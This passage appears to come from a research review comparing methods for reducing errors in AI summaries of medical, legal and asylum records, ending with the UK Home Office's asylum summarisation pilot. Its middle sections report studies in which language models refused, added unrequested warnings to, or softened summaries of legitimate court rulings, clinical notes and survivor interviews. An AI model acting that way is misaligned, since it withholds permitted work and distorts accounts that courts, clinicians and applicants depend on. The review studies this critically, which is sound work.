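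A second detector could recheck only the flagged sentences. If it had the same 80% and 10% rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, it would keep about 10 of the 12 correct flags and 10 of the 98 false ones, so about half of the remaining flags would be right. Real detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be so independent. For example, both detectors may wrongly flag "emesis" when the patient said "vomiting".

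Better summarisers make this problem worse. If a new model left only 3 unsupported sentences in 1,000, the detector with the middle threshold would catch two or three of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in 42 would be right. A detector that was useful with an older model may therefore need to be much more precise to be worth using with a newer one.

Cloud companies sell checkers of this kind as "groundedness" or "grounding" checks. A buyer learns little from a single accuracy figure, since the detector in the example could be advertised as 85% accurate even though only one in nine of its flags is right. The buyer needs to know what share of errors the product catches and what share of good sentences it flags, both measured at the threshold the buyer will use and on documents like the buyer's own.

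### Flagging, deleting, rewriting or withholding

Flagging leaves the decision to the reader, so it can only help if somebody looks at the flags. The other three responses can work automatically, but then false alarms alter or block correct text.

Deletion lowers the hallucination rate but causes omissions. With the middle threshold, deleting every flagged sentence would leave about 890 sentences, of which 3 are unsupported, and the hallucination rate would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%. But it would also remove 98 correct sentences, or one in ten, and some of them could be as important as the one about the penicillin rash. Deletion can lose information even when the flag is right. Removing "She has been vomiting" gets rid of the contradiction, but the next doctor still can't learn from the summary that she has not vomited.

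Rewriting a rejected claim can keep information that deleting it would lose. The system gives a model the claim and the relevant source lines, and asks for a version that the source supports. For example, "She takes propranolol" could become "She took propranolol for migraine until 2023." If the summary invents an eye examination, there is no correct version, so the system should delete the claim. Rewriting can introduce an error when the flag is a false alarm, because the model has been told that a correct sentence is wrong and may change it. The system should therefore check the new sentence too, and keep the original if the model finds nothing to correct.

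Withholding the whole summary is the safest response to a serious error, but it requires a very low false-alarm rate. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of good sentences, each independently, an error-free note of 29 sentences has a 1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95% chance of at least one flag. That chance is still 44% at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and falls to 3% only at a rate of around 0.1%. A hospital could reserve this response for a few kinds of claim, such as doses and allergies, so that fewer sentences can trigger it.

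A model can also review and revise the entire summary without a detector. Asgari and colleagues tried this in two of their 18 experiments. In experiment 14, they took the workflow of experiment 11, their best prompt for structured notes, added a second call to the model to refine the result, and let the model write "unknown" for missing details. In experiment 15, they had the model revise deliberately bad notes that contained hallucinations and omissions, to see how many of the errors it would remove.

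Experiment 15 is a better test of revision than experiment 14, because the experiment 11 notes that experiment 14 revised had only three hallucinations among them to repair. The paper's text gives no error counts for experiments 14 and 15, so it does not show how well revision worked. Asgari and colleagues name experiments 8 and 11 as the two with the fewest errors, which suggests that the extra step in experiment 14 did not clearly improve on experiment 11. A second pass can also add errors, since the model generates the revised note in the same way as the first.

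### Links to the source, and what they miss

A checker that has found the relevant passages can also link each claim in the summary to the lines of the transcript or file it is based on, so the reader can check it without searching. Chung and colleagues' program stores the time of each retrieved statement and the type of note it came from, which would help a reader recognise outdated statements.

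Asgari and colleagues used a simpler version in the software doctors used to mark errors. When a doctor selected part of a note, the software highlighted the closest matching sentences in the transcript. This speeds up checking, but the closest match may not support the claim. For the fabricated "Eye examination normal", the closest line in the invented record would be the one about blurred sight. A hurried reader might take that line as proof and miss that it describes a symptom, not an examination. The system should therefore show the source's wording with each link and clearly flag any claim for which it finds no support.

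Links and claim checks both check only what the summary says, so neither can reveal an omission. A summary that said only "She has headaches" would pass every check. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their study, Llama's summaries had a median length of 164 words, against 334 for the doctors', and the checker did not penalize anything the shorter ones left out.

To find omissions, the system has to check in the other direction, from the source to the summary. When a doctor selected part of the transcript, the software that Asgari and colleagues used also highlighted the closest sentences in the note, so the doctor could see whether the note included that fact. Automating this is harder because most sentences in a transcript should not appear in the note, and a program must decide which ones matter. The best automatic version in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* still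 missed most omissions.

### Filters for violence, sexual content and self-harm

A content-safety filter screens a text for subject and tone without checking whether the source supports it. It lets "No known allergies" through even if the source describes a severe reaction to penicillin. It can also block "The patient tried to hang himself" when that line is faithful to the source and essential to a psychiatric summary. These filters are meant to stop people using models to produce abuse or dangerous instructions, but hospitals, courts and asylum offices handle the same subjects for legitimate reasons.

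Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses, describes such a filter. The filter rates text as safe, low, medium or high for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. By default, it blocks text rated medium or high, both in the prompt and in the model's output. A source text in the prompt can therefore trigger a block before the model has written anything.

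The definitions leave room for ordinary medical language, which counts as safe or low. But several kinds of testimony fall above the limit:

- "Personal experiences about self-harm/suicide" are medium, although another line puts personal experiences of self-harm, including seeking professional help, at low.
- Detailed descriptions of rape and violent sexual abuse are high, and so is any potential reference to sex with a minor.
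- Forced labour, domestic servitude, stalking and forced medical procedures are high under violence.
- References to terrorist groups or to genocide are medium even when the writer doesn't endorse them.

A suicide risk assessment, a child-protection file or an asylum interview could easily contain one of these. Microsoft lets customers change the settings. It trained and tested the text filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, which matters for untranslated transcripts.

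When the filter blocks a request, the software receives either an error message or a marker showing that the filter ended the output. Software that ignores this marker could save an incomplete summary. A reader would then see an ordinary-looking note that omits the events that triggered the filter.

Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, used GPT-4 through Azure on the records of 52 patients from five London hospitals. Azure's default filter blocked prompts containing language it classified as violent. The team solved the problem with a custom configuration but doesn't report how many prompts the filter blocked.

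In *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, Huang, Socrates and colleagues (2024) sent 200 emergency-department notes to GPT-4 through the same service to find out which patients had been in prison. The filter blocked three notes, or 1.5%. With so few cases, the true rate for such notes could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The team had chosen notes that contained words such as "jail" or "handcuffs", and the task was classification, so the figure may not apply to summaries of other records. The researchers excluded the three notes from their analysis rather than cut the offending passages, which might have contained the information they needed. The same risk is a good reason not to censor a record before summarising it.

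Relaxing a content filter's settings may not always stop it from blocking clinical notes. *Azure OpenAI* (Müller, 2025), a developer's post on a Microsoft help forum, describes a tool that turns dictation by psychologists and psychiatrists into notes. The service kept blocking notes that mentioned self-harm even after the developer had relaxed the filter and asked for an official exception. In *Handling Content Filters for generating SOAP Notes for a Medical Use Case* (Elhanafy, 2025), another developer reports that requests for consultation notes could end as "incomplete" even with the self-harm filter at its lowest level of blocking. These are individual reports from late 2025, so they don't show how common the problem is or whether it persists.

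### When the model itself refuses or softens

Turning off the filter doesn't remove the caution a model learned in training. The model can still refuse to summarise a passage, add a warning, or replace explicit details with vaguer words. A refusal is easy to notice. A warning adds something that isn't in the source and may influence how an official sees the case. Vaguer wording is the hardest to detect. If a statement describes rape and the summary mentions "inappropriate behaviour", a claim checker could accept the summary because every word may have some support in the source.

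Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues measured the first two behaviours in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026). The Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where one of the researchers works, runs models on its own computers to draft summaries and translations. The team took 100 extracts from the court's published criminal rulings, choosing the most severe descriptions of sexual and physical violence. They translated the extracts so that they had all of them in German, French, Italian and English, then asked five open models to summarise or translate them. Three language models judged each response by majority vote. The table gives the results for summaries.

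| Model | Refused | Added a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates would be lower for a court's ordinary work, since the extracts came from the most disturbing rulings. The differences between models matter more than the exact figures. Qwen never refused or added a warning, so a model can handle this material without doing either. Apertus would also get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals, but it added a warning to one summary in ten. Refusals were also partly random. The same request could fail once and succeed the next time, so a single trial isn't enough to test a model.

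Wuhrmann and colleagues also tried to measure softening, but they left it out of the results because their three judges didn't score it consistently. So there is no reliable rate for the behaviour that would be most dangerous in a summary of an abuse statement. Vectara's original leaderboard can't provide one either. Tamber and colleagues explain that its creators excluded explicit articles that models might refuse to summarise, so a low hallucination rate there doesn't show how a model treats such texts.

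Smaller models can refuse much more often. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with about 8 billion parameters on extracting key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments in three languages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 19.0% of the requests. When the prompt began by stating that the user was legal counsel at a national supreme court, it refused 40.3% overall and 69.0% in English. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused almost no requests with or without this statement.

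The result for Llama seems to conflict with a finding by Wuhrmann and colleagues. They tested system prompts, which are standing instructions that come before the user's request, on the larger Llama 3.3. A one-sentence prompt identifying the court halved the model's refusals on a selected set of passages, while a longer prompt that explicitly permitted sensitive content reduced them only moderately. The two studies used different models, wordings and passages, so we can't tell which difference explains the opposite results.

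Refusals can also affect some people more than others. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. The models refused 44% of the requests on average, although the prompts usually explained that the work was research. Explicit language and features of African American English made refusals more likely, and one racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult. For some of the men, the models refused to analyze up to 65% of what they had described.

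The study did not test summarisation, and its models were old and very small. But the researchers split most interviews into short passages and sent each one separately, much as many systems do when summarising long documents. If such a system skips the passages that the model refuses, the final summary will read smoothly but omit the worst parts of the person's account. The software should mark the gap, list the pages or minutes it covers, and have a human summarise the missing part.

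## Which approach leaves the fewest errors on the same documents?

Most published comparisons can't show a hospital which of prompting, fine-tuning and output checks would leave the fewest errors in summaries of its own records, because they change the model along with the method.

### What a fair comparison needs

*A dataset and benchmark for hospital course summarization* (2024) compared GPT-4, given example summaries in its prompt, with a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Five clinicians strongly preferred GPT-4's summaries and rated them higher on completeness, conciseness, factual correctness and fluency. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with, so this doesn't show that examples in the prompt work better than fine-tuning. Testing that would require applying both methods to the same model.

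Researchers comparing these methods would have to test them all on the same documents, none of which had been used to train the model or develop the prompt. The same annotators should read all the summaries without knowing which method produced them, and count omissions as well as hallucinations. The summaries should also be of similar length.

### Six versions of one model on the same hospital notes

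Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, come closest to these conditions. They used hospital records from MIMIC and followed the annotation rules of Hegselmann and colleagues. The source was a doctor's account of a hospital stay, and the model had to turn it into one paragraph in plain language for the patient. Most of the work used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters, in these ways:

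- Prompting: the model receives the doctor's account and a short instruction.
- SFT: the team trains the model on summaries that clinicians wrote for patients.
- Revision without a detector: the model receives its own draft together with the source, and corrects the draft.
- Detector-guided revision: a detector marks suspect phrases in the draft, and the model removes or corrects each one unless the source supports it. The detector then checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing or reaches a fixed limit.
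- Preference tuning on revisions: the team uses DPO, with the revised summary as the good example and the original draft as the bad one. The tuned model then writes its summaries in a single pass.

The last method needs no human annotation for training because the detector and the model together produce the pairs. The team tried two detectors. One was MedCAT, a program that links medical terms in the source and the summary to medical catalogues and flags those without support. The other was a language model prompted with the kinds of error to look for.

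Two clinicians marked the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which version had produced it, and the team then resolved their disagreements. Clinicians also rated the summaries for quality. In the table, "consistency" is their rating for agreement with the source and "relevance" is their rating for choice of content, both out of 5.

| Llama-3.1-8B with | Unsupported additions | Contradictions | Total | Consistency | Relevance |
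|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Revision, no detector | 29 | 2 | 31 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Revision guided by MedCAT | 24 | 1 | 25 | 4.08 | 4.13 |
| Revision guided by prompted detector | 17 | 5 | 22 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Preference tuning on MedCAT revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

SFT nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. Unsupported conditions rose from 8 to 15, procedures from 2 to 11 and medicines from 1 to 8. This would be expected if the clinicians' summaries used for training contained facts from elsewhere in the file. Unlike the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, this one includes the model without fine-tuning, so it can show that the hospital would have done better not to train on those summaries. The increase would have been easy to miss, because the tuned model wrote more fluently and coherently and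 the average of its four quality ratings barely changed, from 3.79 to 3.75.

Asking the model to revise its own draft without a detector didn't reduce the total number of errors. Contradictions fell from 8 to 2, but unsupported additions rose, and unsupported medicines alone went from 1 to 6. This may be because the prompt included an instruction to check the draft for missing procedures, medicines, vital signs and test results and to add any that were in the source, which gave the model more opportunities to add something wrong. The prompt for detector-guided revision had the same instruction, so the marked phrases were the main difference. With them, the total fell to 25 or 22.

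Preference tuning left the fewest hallucinations. It reduced only unsupported additions, while contradictions stayed at 8. Hegselmann and colleagues saw the same pattern when they cleaned their training examples.

It is still surprising, because the training pairs came from MedCAT-guided revision, which left only one contradiction on the test notes. The pairs probably included some corrected contradictions, but the tuned model doesn't seem to have learned from them. Revision lets the model compare a finished draft with the source, a step the tuned model doesn't have. Revising the tuned model's summaries might therefore remove more errors than either method alone, but Seethakantha and colleagues don't report trying this.

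### How firm are these results?

The counts are small and probably come from 20 notes, though Seethakantha and colleagues don't state the number. Their average ratings for these versions are all multiples of 0.025 after rounding, as they would be if two people each rated 20 summaries. Hegselmann and colleagues also tested their models on 20 patients. If there were 20 notes, the prompted model made about 1.5 hallucinations per summary and the preference-tuned one 0.75.

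The next table uses the same chance calculation for these counts as for Asgari and colleagues' two prompts. The calculation treats errors as independent, so the percentages probably make the evidence look stronger than it is.

| Comparison | Hallucinations | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only and SFT | 29 and 57 | Below 1% |
| Prompt only and preference tuning | 29 and 15 | About 5% |
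| Prompt only and best guided revision | 29 and 22 | About 40% |
| Best guided revision and preference tuning | 22 and 15 | About 32% |

Only the harm from supervised fine-tuning is clear. Preference tuning probably helps, but the counts don't show whether it works better than detector-guided revision.

Seethakantha and colleagues label their main results for guided revision and preference tuning "best" but don't explain how they chose the variants. They print four prompts for the language-model detector, and give results for preference tuning with only one of the two detectors. If they chose variants by their test results, the reported error counts are partly luck and probably somewhat too low. For example, if two variants would each make 18 errors on average and differed only by chance, the better of the two would typically show about 16.

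The largest gap is omissions, because the team reports neither the length of the summaries nor the number of missing facts. A model that had learned to include less would therefore look better in the table. The relevance rating offers some reassurance. It rose from 3.23 to 3.90 with preference tuning, and it would probably have fallen if the model had dropped important content. But it rates the whole paragraph, so it is a poor substitute for checking whether specific facts, such as the penicillin allergy, are included.

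Results from two smaller models give limited support to preference tuning. With it, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. A single clinician checked these summaries for hallucinations, so the counts aren't strictly comparable with those for the larger Llama. A language model rated the summaries' quality. Still, Gemma with only a prompt made 15 hallucinations, as many as the larger Llama after preference tuning, so the choice of base model may have mattered as much as the method.

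GPT-5, which the team tested only with a prompt, made 36 hallucinations, although its fluency and coherence ratings (both 4.73) were higher than those of any version of Llama-3.1-8B. The difference between GPT-5's 36 and Llama's 29 doesn't establish that a small open model is more faithful than a large commercial one, because a difference that size would arise by chance nearly half the time, and GPT-5 may have written longer or more explanatory paragraphs. Developers have since released stronger models. The team didn't test a leading model with the detector-guided revision it used on Llama, which is the experiment a hospital would most want.

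### Other comparisons from 2026

Fine-tuning did far more damage in a study of financial summaries. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained one version of Mistral-7B on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, and another on those plus 2,500 examples of financial questions and arithmetic. The second version was meant to test whether a model that is better with numbers invents fewer of them. Each version then summarised 240 texts, 80 of them excerpts from real company reports.

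The original model put an invented amount of money in 5.4% of its summaries. The version trained on financial writing did so in 82.5%, and the version with added arithmetic in 90.8% (the paper's abstract gives 98%). When the source contained no absolute amounts, the original model invented one 0.8% of the time, and the fine-tuned models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

Li and Liu also tested whether the larger amount of training explained the difference between the two tuned versions. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and it invented amounts in 64.6% of its summaries. This rate was lower than either of the others, partly because this version sometimes repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. The difference was therefore more likely due to the questions and arithmetic than to the number of examples.

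The fine-tuned models repeated some invented figures, such as "USD 3.3 billion", in summaries of unrelated texts, and the most common figures appeared in 37% to 50% of their outputs. Li and Liu conclude that the models had memorised stock phrases that included the numbers. A model learns to write "500 mg" after the name of a drug in the same way. Such extreme rates probably reflect these particular synthetic training examples, so they are a poor guide to what fine-tuning on varied, real documents would do. But an institution that tested only whether the summaries sounded professional could have put one of these models into use.

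Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models*, compared three ways of writing discharge summaries with fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 4,349 records from a thyroid surgery department in China. The models wrote summaries guided by a few examples, by reasoning step by step, or with a "self-evaluation" loop. Software divides the patient's record into pieces, and the model checks whether the summary includes each piece and adds what is missing, for up to three cycles.

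This loop targets omissions, which the other methods in this section mostly ignore. It resembles the fact-by-fact check that worked best for judge models, but unlike the failed extraction prompt of Asgari and colleagues, it lets the model keep the original record as well as the pieces. The loop raised BERTScore by 6.9% and ROUGE-L by 69.6% compared with the few-shot prompt, and by 4.1% and only 0.4% compared with step-by-step reasoning. Neither score measures how many omissions the loop repaired or how many errors it introduced. Human evaluators also rated its summaries higher for accuracy and completeness.

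### Examples in the prompt or fine-tuning?

Older studies compared putting example summaries in the prompt with training the model on them. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same open models, using short radiology reports and patients' questions. They selected the training examples most similar to the new document for the prompt. They fine-tuned the models with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the original weights to save memory.

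For the stronger open models, fine-tuning usually gave better results than prompting with a single example. With enough examples in the prompt, however, most models did better than even the best fine-tuned one.

The scores again measured similarity to reference summaries, and they correlated only weakly (about 0.2) with doctors' preferences. The many-example prompts drew on the same collection of summaries as fine-tuning, so they avoided training but not the work of collecting examples. A hospital with only a handful of good summaries can still use them in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning usually requires hundreds or thousands, according to Van Veen and colleagues.

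Their best combination was GPT-4 with as many examples as would fit. Ten doctors compared its summaries with those of medical experts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the model's in 36% of cases and the experts' in 19%, and judged the rest equivalent. The model invented information in 5% of the samples and the experts in 12%, though some of the experts' additions may have been true facts from outside the source. The two sets of summaries were nearly the same length (47 and 44 tokens on average for radiology reports), so length doesn't explain why the model's were more complete. The doctors did not read any summaries by fine-tuned models, so their ratings don't show which method is more faithful.

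Prompts and fine-tuning also affect each other, which makes it hard to treat them as competing approaches. In *Revelata at the FinLLM Challenge Task*, Kawamura, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to write headlines for financial news, using 7,803 articles and training it separately with different prompts. Before training, they removed headlines that named a company missing from the article, a simple way to filter out unsupported facts.

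| Version | Words that begin the model's answer | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, simple instruction | "Title:" | 0.402 |
| Fine-tuned, simple instruction | "Title:" | 0.446 |
| Fine-tuned, best of four complex instructions | "Title:" | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuned, simple instruction | None | 0.412 |
| Fine-tuned, simple instruction | "Here is a headline with strong SEO potential:" | 0.500 |

Fine-tuning with the same prompt added 0.044 to the score. Changing only the opening words of the answer moved the fine-tuned model's score by up to 0.088, twice that gain. If a comparison tests each method with only one prompt, the winner can therefore depend on which prompt is used. Kawamura and colleagues ran the untuned model with only one prompt, so we don't know how much of the final gain was possible without training. In the same competition, Guo, Sanz-Cruzado and McCreadie (*University of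 Glasgow at the FinLLM Challenge Task*, 2024) tried few-shot prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and their fine-tuned model came first.

Both results measure how closely the output matches headlines (ROUGE-1 counts shared single words). They are reasons to tune the prompt and the weights together, but they provide almost no evidence about factual errors.

### Does a medical model make fewer errors?

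A hospital can also use a model that somebody else has trained on medical text. Van Veen and colleagues tested this by comparing Alpaca, a general model, with Med-Alpaca, a version of it further trained on medical questions and answers. The medical version wrote worse summaries in most of their tests. Training a model to know more medicine can weaken its ability to summarise medical notes.

*A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation* describes a similar setback. Researchers trained Llama 2 on text from the field and then had it turn therapists' rough notes into full ones. Its notes were worse than the original chat model's because they were too short, left out important details and often misrepresented what the therapist had written. The original model also left out and misrepresented details, but its notes had the right length and format and reflected the rough notes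 better.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. The median general model gave answers without hallucinations 76.6% of the time, against 51.3% for the median medical model (95% confidence interval for the difference, 18.7 to 31.3 points). Step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's share of hallucination-free answers from 87.6% to above 97%.

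These numbers come mostly from tasks without a source to summarise. In some, the model had to supply the title of a medical article from its catalogue number. Others tested whether it noticed that a question was nonsense, or that none of the offered answers was right. These tasks measure recall and reasoning, whereas a summariser has the facts in its prompt and has to report them. The two groups also contained different base models. Several of the medical models were small adaptations of early Llama models, while the other group included some of the strongest commercial models of the time, so we can't attribute the gap to medical training.

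It is even less safe to assume that the result on reasoning applies to summaries, since Zahraei and colleagues found that reasoning first could make them less faithful. One finding by Kim and colleagues may apply better. Doctors who examined the remaining hallucinations attributed 64% to 72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than to missing knowledge. Summaries also contain both kinds of error.

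### What each approach costs

With differences this small and uncertain, cost can reasonably decide between detector-guided revision and preference tuning. The main costs fall at different times.

| Approach | Before use | For each summary | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Expert review of errors in trial summaries | One model call | New tests, perhaps a new prompt |
| Detector-guided revision | Choice and testing of a detector | A draft, then a check and a revision in each round | New tests of model and detector |
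| SFT | Hundreds or thousands of good reference summaries, then training | One model call | New training and tests |
| Preference tuning on revisions | A detector, many drafts and revisions, then training | One model call | New drafts, revisions, training and tests |

Computing time for training is no longer the main obstacle. *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three sizes of Flan-T5, an older open model. LoRA gave the best results while training less than 1% of the parameters, although no clinicians rated the summaries. The developers of the occupational therapy model also say that fine-tuning takes little computation.

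People's time is more expensive. Answers to questions about research articles are easier to mark than summaries, but Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, still had to prepare 4,000 answers with explanations, 16 for each of 250 studies. Their alternative to fine-tuning was a prompt with if-then rules for each question. A hospital already has thousands of summaries on file, but they are uncleaned, like those that doubled Llama's hallucinations. Preference tuning on revisions avoids the expense of people's time because software makes the training pairs, though any false alarms and missed errors from the detector end up in those pairs.

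Every approach has to be tested, which takes time. Annotators working for Hegselmann and colleagues took about 21 minutes to check a summary for hallucinations. At that pace, repeating the comparison of the six versions of Llama on 20 notes would take each annotator 42 hours for the 120 summaries, not including time to check for omissions.

Revision makes each summary slower. If each model call takes ten seconds, a draft followed by three checks and three revisions takes 70 seconds, compared with ten for a tuned model. A doctor who wants to sign the note before the next patient would notice the delay, but an office that prepares files overnight would not. The self-evaluation loop of Li, Feng and colleagues is slower still, because a record split into 20 pieces could need 60 checks over three cycles.

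An institution that holds the weights can run the checks with less computation. Lakara and colleagues built a detector that uses signals from inside a small model instead of another round of generated text. The signals are the probability each layer assigns to the chosen token and how much attention goes to the source compared with the words already written. A simple classifier uses them to estimate whether the summary contains a hallucination. They report reasonable accuracy even on summaries by much larger models, but such a detector would still need testing on records like the institution's own.

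Changing the model undoes some of this work. A prompt can be reused as a starting point, but a LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with. Preference pairs made from an old model's drafts train a new model to avoid errors it may not make. Producing new pairs is mostly automatic, but the clinicians have to test the result again. By then, a newer model with a plain prompt may already make fewer errors than the tuned one.

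## What happened when AI summaries were used on asylum and hospital records?

Institutions began using AI summaries of asylum and hospital records before anyone had established which method leaves the fewest errors. Their evaluations report error rates for real summaries, and a few also test whether users notice the mistakes. But most institutions disclose little about the model or the prompt, so it is hard to tell what produced a given error rate.

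### The Home Office pilot in 2024

Officials who decide asylum claims in Britain read the transcript of the applicant's interview, which can be 50 pages or longer. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript with a language model, which the Open Rights Group identifies as GPT-4o.

The Home Office tried the tool in two asylum units for eight weeks from May 2024 and another eight weeks from September. Sixty decision-makers used it in the first phase and 45 in the second, and in each phase a comparison group of 15 worked without it. The users logged 334 cases and the comparison groups logged 95.

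Technical specialists checked every summary before a decision-maker saw it. They removed 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. With the remaining summaries, users reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than the comparison group, a saving of 32%. That works out to about 72 minutes per review without the tool and 49 with it. Some users said they saved very little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. The designers had left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

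The Home Office also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. This was probably six people, because only 26 answered the survey after the first phase. Of those 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it contained the right amount of information. Only six people responded after the second phase, and the Home Office excluded their answers.

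Reviewers then checked a sample of decisions from both groups. A similar share of each group passed, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions.

### What the pilot did not measure

The specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the similar quality of decisions doesn't show what would happen if those summaries reached decision-makers. The pilot also didn't test whether decision-makers would have noticed the flaws. The Home Office could have tested this safely by giving decision-makers flawed summaries of closed cases.

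The 9% includes only summaries that specialists judged unfit to use, so the share with any error may be much higher. In a study by Williams and colleagues, doctors who looked for every error in GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits found at least one in 67% of them, although the sources were much shorter than an asylum interview. The specialists may have missed some errors or let minor ones pass. The Home Office reports no second check of the summaries they approved, and it doesn't separate invented facts from missing ones or grade either by severity.

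Errors may also have affected some applicants more than others. The Open Rights Group points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the flawed summaries were distributed by nationality, language or case complexity. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test all groups.

The 23-minute saving includes only the decision-makers' time. If a specialist needed more than 23 minutes to compare a summary with a 50-page transcript, the pilot used more staff time than it saved.

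The Home Office interviewed 11 people to find out whether officials relied on the summaries too much. None of them thought that a summary had influenced a decision, but interviews can't reveal an influence that people don't notice.

### The rollout in April 2026

On 20 April 2026, the minister responsible, Norris, answered a question in Parliament about the error rates of AI tools in asylum work. Norris gave the pilot's figures of 9% and 23% for the summarisation tool and said it was not yet in operational use. The tool went into use a week later.

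In answer to another question, about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris pointed to the duty to read all the evidence and to regular checks on whether officials had considered every document submitted in support of a claim. The department would evaluate the tool as it does its AI search tool for country policy, which experts continue to test and whose errors staff can report to a dedicated inbox. These arrangements were still "being set out" on the day the summarisation tool went live.

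The reply did not mention specialists checking each summary before decision-makers saw it, which had been the pilot's main safeguard. If the Home Office has dropped that check, decision-makers now receive the kind of summary that specialists used to remove.

Outsiders can't judge the tool's design, because the Home Office has refused to disclose the prompt. The department has said the tool doesn't learn from its users, but someone could still have fine-tuned the model beforehand. It has not described any automatic check of the finished summaries. The Open Rights Group adds that Azure regularly replaces model versions, which could change the tool's behaviour in ways the department doesn't control. So the 9% figure from 2024 may no longer apply.

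The department has also withheld other documents. It says it completed equality impact assessments for both tools, but it refused to give Foxglove, a campaign group, the one for the summarisation tool, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. In *Asylum: Impact Assessments*, a written answer from April 2026, another Home Office minister, Mike Tapp, said the department had not confirmed whether it would publish a data protection assessment. The department also refused someone else's request for information about the evaluation of the pilots. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, upheld that refusal in the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), on the grounds that the information related to the formulation of government policy and had been provided in confidence.

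### The legal criticism and the government's reply

In March 2026, the Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum cases are probably unlawful. The opinion is legal advice to a campaign group and does not bind any court. The group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* presents the opinion as a basis for applicants to challenge decisions.

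The barristers' main objection, according to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, is about fairness. The Home Office apparently doesn't tell applicants that a model has summarised their interview, and it doesn't show them the summary, although they are well placed to spot mistakes in it. The barristers argue that applicants have a right to be told about the summary and to see it.

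The barristers also argue that the department may not have investigated the tools enough. Under the *Tameside* duty in English law, public bodies must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they act. They think this includes assessing the tools' accuracy, risk of bias and effect on decisions, and whether a method without AI could save as much time.

The opinion also argues that officials must consider all the relevant evidence. An official who relies on the summary could overlook something the applicant said or base a decision on a serious factual mistake. The opinion raises issues under data protection and equality law too, since the interviews contain information about religion, political beliefs and sexual orientation.

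The government responds to such criticism by saying there is a "human in the loop", meaning a person reviews the material and makes the decision. Norris told Parliament that AI does not make decisions on asylum applications and that officials cannot decide a claim with the tool alone. Human review resolves the argument about evidence if officials read the whole transcript, but the argument about fairness remains because applicants still can't correct a summary they never see.

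The Open Rights Group replies that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Reading all the evidence doesn't involve comparing the two documents, so an official could read all 50 pages and still copy a wrong date from the summary when writing the decision days later.

The Open Rights Group also says the Home Office admitted that it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, a set of principles from February 2025. The department explained this by referring to the pilots, which took place before the Playbook came out. The group objects that both tools went into full use afterwards.

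### A tool built into hospital records

Hospitals have published more about errors than the Home Office has. In a study posted in August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic IP Insights across the seven hospitals of the Mount Sinai health system in New York. The tool summarises a patient's notes inside Epic's patient-record software. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) gives the main results.

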